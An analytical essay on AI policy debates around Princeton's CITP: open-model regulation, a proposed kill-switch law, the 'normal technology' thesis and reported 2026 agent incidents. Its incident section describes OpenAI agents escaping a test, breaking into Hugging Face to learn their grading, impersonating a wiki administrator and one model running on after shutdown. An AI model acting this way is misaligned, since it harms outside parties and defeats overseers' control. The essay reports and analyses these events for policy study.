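Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, spoke at CITP on 8 October 2024 about laws that restrict open models without mentioning them. In the abstract of his talk, *The Opportunity, Threat, and Shadow Regulation of Open Models in AI*, he called this "surreptitious" regulation. He argued that few policymakers want to ban open models, but that policymakers can write a rule for all developers that only developers of closed models can follow.

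His main example that summer was SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most powerful models. In Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, he objected to three kinds of duty:

- **Preventing misuse:** Developers had to protect their models against harmful use or modification, although anyone can modify a downloaded copy. The duty extended to cases where a skilled attacker spent $10 million on changes and caused losses of $500 million.
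- **Tracing actions:** Developers had to be able to attribute an AI system's actions to the underlying model. Brooks compared this to making a paper company monitor what its customers write.
- **Shutting down:** Earlier drafts required the ability to shut a model down fully.

Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, a developer of open models, when he wrote the article, so his employer stood to gain from a narrower bill. He described the duties as "binding guarantees" while complaining that the bill relied on vague standards of what was "reasonable". A duty to take reasonable precautions is weaker than a guarantee, but uncertainty about what a jury would consider reasonable could still discourage a developer from publishing a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill nine days before the seminar.

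If publishing a model makes some harms harder to stop, a neutral safety rule should affect open models more, so a heavier burden on them is not necessarily a drafting mistake. Brooks's argument is most convincing when a rule requires something that no open-model developer could do, as the shutdown requirement did.

### Why a developer cannot recall a model

When a company keeps a model's weights (its trained parameters) private, it runs the model on servers it controls, and customers send requests and receive results. The company can shut the model down by stopping the servers or blocking the customers.

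Someone who downloads a model's weights has a complete copy and can run it on their own or rented computers without contacting the developer again. If the developer takes down the original file or withdraws the licence, the copies remain. Users could also remove a built-in off switch, because they control the software that runs the model. Brooks noted that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in a month.

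This limit has remained through several changes in policy. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency declined to recommend restrictions on open weights and proposed to monitor their risks instead, as Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* describes. That May, large AI companies made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul, which Sloan (2024) reported for Fortune in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*. The "kill switch" was a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the company could not keep its risks within limits, not a device for turning off a model already in use.

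CITP scheduled a special event on this history, *From Voluntary Commitments to Mandatory Kill Switches*, for 15 October 2026. The Princeton Computer Science calendar lists no speakers or abstract, so only the subtitle indicates the argument. It suggests that some parts of the dispute over regulating weights have changed and others have not.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a mandatory version on 23 July 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Providing a system for purely personal, academic or non-commercial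 purposes would be exempt.

The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would write the detailed rules. Companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

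If the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event would count:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
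- loss of control, which includes a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

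None of these events would count if they happened during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion matters because of an incident disclosed shortly before the bill was introduced, in which OpenAI models broke out of an internal test of their hacking skills and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the models escaped. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of a test.

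Lieu cites another episode as proof that the government needs the new power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Lieu considers the restriction a blunt use of a trade law, but his bill might not have helped, because its emergency power applies after an incident and a weakness found in a test would probably not count as one.

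On 6 August, Congressman Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass the bill that year in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current two-year term ends in early January 2027.

The bill's effect on open models depends on how a company distributes them. A developer that only posts weights for download would fall outside the bill because it does not offer a hosted service. A cloud company that hosts another developer's open model could be covered. A company that both sells hosted access and publishes the weights could stop its own servers but not other people's copies, and the text does not make clear whether that would be enough. The department would update the definitions every year, taking into account how developers make weights available, so it could exempt open models or cover more of them. Brooks's concern about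 indirect restrictions would apply to these updates.

### Whether open models should be exempt from risk rules

The day after the bill's introduction, technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that compares open models to the open-source software behind much of the internet and urges the government to avoid premature restrictions that would reduce competition or push innovation abroad. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories within days, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon. Brooks has gone further, arguing that even the most advanced models should be open because keeping them behind paywalls would give a few companies too much power.

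Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects some critics' claim that free models will destroy the investment needed to build better ones. It argues that free models are little threat to the best models if customers still pay for those, and that customers who switch have decided the better models are not worth the price.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a ban on open models as a class but wants them to face the same safety review as closed ones. The Trump administration's voluntary review programme apparently excludes open models. MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and he sees no reason why that should exempt the newer model from testing.

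One objection to open models is that users can remove their safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy does not report whether the answer was accurate or went beyond published knowledge, and assessing the marginal risk would require knowing both. He replies that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. That is true, but a company that hosts a closed model can watch for such attempts and block the user.

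Another objection is that a ban on a dangerous open model would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that most people download model weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and the US government can regulate both. Removing a model from those services would make it harder to find and use, though a determined group that already had a copy could keep using it. He accepts that foreign companies and servers are a harder problem, and proposes cooperating with China, using access to the US market as leverage.

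A developer cannot recall an open model after publishing it, because it cannot shut down other people's copies. This supports Brooks's position on duties that apply after publication and MacCarthy's on tests before it. The developer can test the model before release, and has more reason to do so because it cannot undo the release. Those tests should include versions without safeguards, since some users will remove the safeguards.

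Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in the Wisconsin Law Review that a model can be partly open, and that the law should deal separately with each component a developer can release. A regulator could, for example, let a developer publish its code and documentation while withholding the weights until outside researchers had tested the model through a hosted service.

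## How CITP's director and speakers treat AI safety

In her seminar on 19 September 2023, Shazeda Ahmed examined the people who work on AI safety and how they arrive at their beliefs. There is no recording, but Ahmed and four CITP colleagues later published a paper on the subject in the journal First Monday.

### Ahmed: the community behind the claims

Ahmed and her colleagues describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. According to the Princeton CITP abstract, the community's founding ideas come from effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good), longtermism (giving great weight to future generations) and the study of threats to humanity's survival.

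The researchers traced these ideas and then analysed four places where the community forms and spreads them: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In the paper's opening example, a student reads about superintelligence in a campus group, joins online debates, takes a job building language models and keeps up with safety research through the same forums. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also helped by funding many such projects in 2022, and the community outlasted his bankruptcy.

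One objection is that a community's origins do not settle whether its claims are true. The worry about losing control of machines is also much older than this community, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Ahmed and her colleagues answer only part of the objection. They set out to describe the community, not to refute it, but they consider understanding its culture crucial to evaluating its claims.

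That is reasonable for claims that rest on expert judgement. If 50 forecasters learned about AI from the same forum, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who reached the same view separately. A shared source matters much less for an experiment that outsiders can repeat, or for the records of a computer break-in.

The study also leaves open what should count as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, but they argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers talk about the field. Under this definition, most of CITP's talks on auditing and fairness would be safety research.

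### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate at CITP, cite Ahmed's study in the first footnote of their own account of AI's future, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published on 15 April 2025. By "normal" they do not mean trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that its effects depend on a long chain of events:

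1. **Invention:** researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. **Innovation:** companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor.
3. **Adoption:** people start using the product, for instance to make simple apps.
4. **Adaptation:** organisations and habits change to take advantage of it.

Each step takes time. The AlphaZero program learned to play games such as chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years, until their owners reorganised them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if invention becomes much faster.

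Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's intelligence from its power. They argue that a system, however capable, has to gain power over the world before it can cause a catastrophe. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to align the systems' goals with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power by giving each system access only to what it needs, monitoring it, and installing "circuit breakers" that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

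In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. They expect the developer to shut down and redesign such a robot long before anyone trusts it with something important.

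### Resilience and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject restricting who can have powerful AI (nonproliferation) because restrictions concentrate power and fail once somebody gets around them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, acknowledges that the slow spread of technology does not protect anyone from misuse, because a criminal can use a new model without waiting for a company to reorganise. The defence has to come from measures such as finding software flaws in hospitals and power grids, or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The paper estimates that restrictions would delay access to dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, and says governments should use any such delay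 to prepare.

Most of these measures would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. The exceptions are those that make powerful models widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor favour them so that no company or government controls all the models, but admit that they could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Anyone who considers such a system likely has good reason to reject these measures and accept the rest of the programme.

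### Narayanan on self-improvement

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor said their framework would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves. Narayanan was more cautious in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He defended the framework "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he encouraged researchers to develop skills that complement AI.

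His CITP talk, scheduled for 8 September 2026 and based on work with Gabriel Unger, applies that advice to the design of AI agents. In the talk's abstract, he contrasts automation, which replaces workers, with augmentation, which makes them more capable. He argues that automation is struggling even commercially, and that agents built for collaboration would require more research on how people and computers work together. The abstract gives no figures for the commercial claim. Even if the claim is right today, companies may return to automation once agents become more dependable.

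Later that month, Narayanan responded on Substack to a chart from Anthropic that showed AI taking over more of the company's work. He objected to treating several different developments as one. A company can hand tasks to AI without automating the whole process, and automating it does not necessarily speed up progress. Faster progress would not amount to recursive self-improvement, which might not cause an "intelligence explosion".

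Software engineering is his main evidence. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and the benefits to users are unclear. He expects people to keep the tasks that are hardest to specify, which link the automated tasks together. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not learn those tasks too, since companies can pay people to record themselves at work and train models on the recordings. The two disagree about what AI will be able to do in the future, which cannot be settled by how software teams have used it so far.

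Narayanan thinks the people who connect these tasks also provide a way to keep control. He therefore considers "closed-loop" self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human involvement, a better target for regulation than computing power. Existing rules often use computing power because it is easy to measure. President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model, and the EU's AI Act applies extra scrutiny at 10²⁵. But as Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out, developers already want to use less computing power, so a capable future model may fall below these thresholds.

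A closed loop is closer to the danger but harder to define, because a company could keep one employee who approves every step without understanding it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that such reviewers can become rubber stamps. A waiting period would be easier to check. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. He proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The delay would give people time to examine the model, though it would not guarantee that they understood it.

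### The 2026 agent incidents

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how their hacking test was graded. The break-in tested the claim that companies would stop a misbehaving system early. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which Mihir Kshirsagar of CITP wrote with three co-authors, reconstructs the events from public records.

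| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Staff saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Did not shut it down |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led staff to about 1,200 agents sharing more than 70,000 messages and files | Let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | An alert revealed that the message-board software had been compromised at administrator level | Made partial fixes, then resumed the test |
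| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July |
| 23–29 July | One model was still active after the shutdown | Shut down the research models on 23 July, stopped training on 25 July and found the last active model on 29 July |

Nguyen and colleagues present the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident as a conventional failure of safeguards for which OpenAI should be held accountable. They object to the word "rogue" because it shifts attention from managers' decisions to the software. Constantin's *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that security researchers likewise considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* instead calls it a "clear warning shot" and predicts more serious incidents as capabilities grow.

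In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept parts of both accounts. They say known methods would have prevented the attack and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they don't think control is solved, and they want more research on it, practical tools and changes in how companies are run. They expect extra money to achieve more if it is spent on control rather than alignment.

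They also admit mistakes in their 2025 essay. They had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking. The second admission is the most damaging, because they had assumed in their paperclip example that a developer would respond to bad behaviour by shutting the system down, but OpenAI saw repeated warnings and resumed the test.

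Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the agents hid their activity badly and people noticed it before it caused serious harm. However, the public record includes only incidents that somebody detected and disclosed. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German wiki and imitated its administrator's name by swapping in a Cyrillic letter. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did.

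The incidents show that agents will break into other companies' systems to do well on a test, and that a leading developer can fail to stop them despite several alerts. They do not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or could resist a determined shutdown. The model that OpenAI found on 29 July suggests a more basic problem, that a company may not know everything it has running.

### The case for a faster and more dangerous path

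Some critics think Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate how soon AI could escape human control. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes companies automating AI research and reaching superintelligence within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor called Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but said his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong, which he conceded. The disagreement is now about how a system in a laboratory would gain power outside it, and his record gives less support to his view on that question.

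The technology is improving fast. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

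A model that fails half the time is not ready to work unsupervised, and most of METR's tasks are in software, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast hospitals or courts will change. They are better evidence of how fast AI research will change, because it relies heavily on software. A company that builds a model can also use it in its own research immediately, so several of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe barely apply.

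Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR also studied Anthropic directly and estimated that the company had made two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance but stressed that the estimate was uncertain. Anthropic, which commissioned the study shortly before selling shares to the public, redacted the most useful evidence. The finding suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that the process can run without people or that each gain will produce a larger one.

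Paul Christiano, who opened Princeton's separate alignment seminar in 2024, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

The attack on Hugging Face fits that description closely, because the agents were trying to find out how they were being graded. It is much weaker evidence for the timetable. If METR's trend continued for three years, the time horizon would double ten times, from 27 hours to about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Such systems could be far more dangerous, but the calculation is not evidence of whether they would seek control or whether people could stop them.

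Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probability estimates for AI catastrophe because there are no comparable past events and no precise model to calculate from. The same objection applies to a confident claim that the risk is negligible. Christiano's warning is a reason to test shutdown procedures and outside monitoring now, even for someone who doubts the date he gives.

### Watters: refusing to call AI normal

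Audrey Watters, a writer on education technology, criticizes the thesis from the opposite direction. In Watters (2026), *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, she dismisses predictions of superintelligence as exaggerated but thinks the word "normal" makes AI seem inevitable, when in her view people can refuse it. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation.

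She is wrong to suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI mundane. Her claim that AI still does not work as advertised is hard to reconcile with its recent results in software and mathematics. Her point about power is better. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor do discuss inequality and reject the idea that technology determines its own future, but they also ask governments to help AI spread. A school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor needs to know that it can decline, as well as how to use the product safely.

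### Cohen and the Riemann hypothesis

The speed of AI research may also depend on whether AI can create new ideas. In his September seminar, Joshua Cohen found no case of AI creating a new framework. He counted AI's proof that non-sofic groups exist, a result in abstract algebra, as an invention within an existing framework. According to the CITP abstract, creating a new framework requires imagination to break a problem down in a new way, judgement to assess the resulting structure, and tenacity to keep exploring.

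Two months later, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was produced with AI. Cohen ranked Wiles's proof by its methods and their influence, so the fame of the problem does not decide the question.

Mathematicians can already check whether the new proof relies on a framework absent from earlier work. If it does, and the AI system devised that framework, Cohen's doubts about current approaches would be hard to defend, even before anyone can judge the framework's influence on later work. If the proof combines known methods, it belongs in his second tier. It would still weaken doubts about tenacity, since mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for more than 160 years.

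The distinction matters less for safety than for mathematics. The attack on Hugging Face used familiar techniques, and AI could speed up AI research considerably by running ordinary experiments faster.

### Safety research and teaching at Princeton

CITP has also hosted technical work on alignment. On 28 March 2024, Serena Booth, then an AI policy fellow in the US Senate, gave a public lecture partly about reward functions, the rules that determine which results earn a learning system points. According to the abstract of Princeton CITP's *Building Human-AI Alignment*, even experts working on a trivial problem often wrote rules that failed to express what they wanted. Many also tailored their rules to one learning algorithm, so the rules might not work with another.

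Booth found a related fault in the common method of training AI on people's preferences. The method makes a mistaken assumption about how people express their preferences, and she proposed a better assumption. She also presented a method for finding situations in which a system fails. Her results give some support to Christiano's concern about rewards, since designers with good intentions and a simple task still got the rewards wrong.

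Peter Henderson, who gave CITP's 2023 lecture on AI, law and policy, taught Princeton University's graduate seminar *AI Safety & Alignment* (2025), which covered both technical and political approaches. Its topics included attacks on safeguards, the inner workings of models, liability and concentrated power. Students debated research papers in panels of two critics and two proponents, and the audience scored each paper before and after the debate. Guest speakers included Boaz Barak, who spoke about training models to reason about safety rules before answering, and Nicholas Carlini, who spoke in the week on evaluation and red-teaming.

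Narayanan, Kapoor and CITP's founder, Ed Felten, also contributed to an international AI safety report by 100 experts, as Ali (2025) describes in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Kapoor led the section on open models, which drew on CITP's 2023 workshop. As an example of low marginal risk, he cited an MIT class in which a language model supplied bioweapon-making information that was already on Wikipedia.

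After US Vice President J. D. Vance called in February 2025 for a shift from AI safety to opportunity, Kapoor said the debate had moved too far from evidence toward speculation about human extinction. But he also warned that if governments openly disavowed safety, companies would take greater risks with their products.
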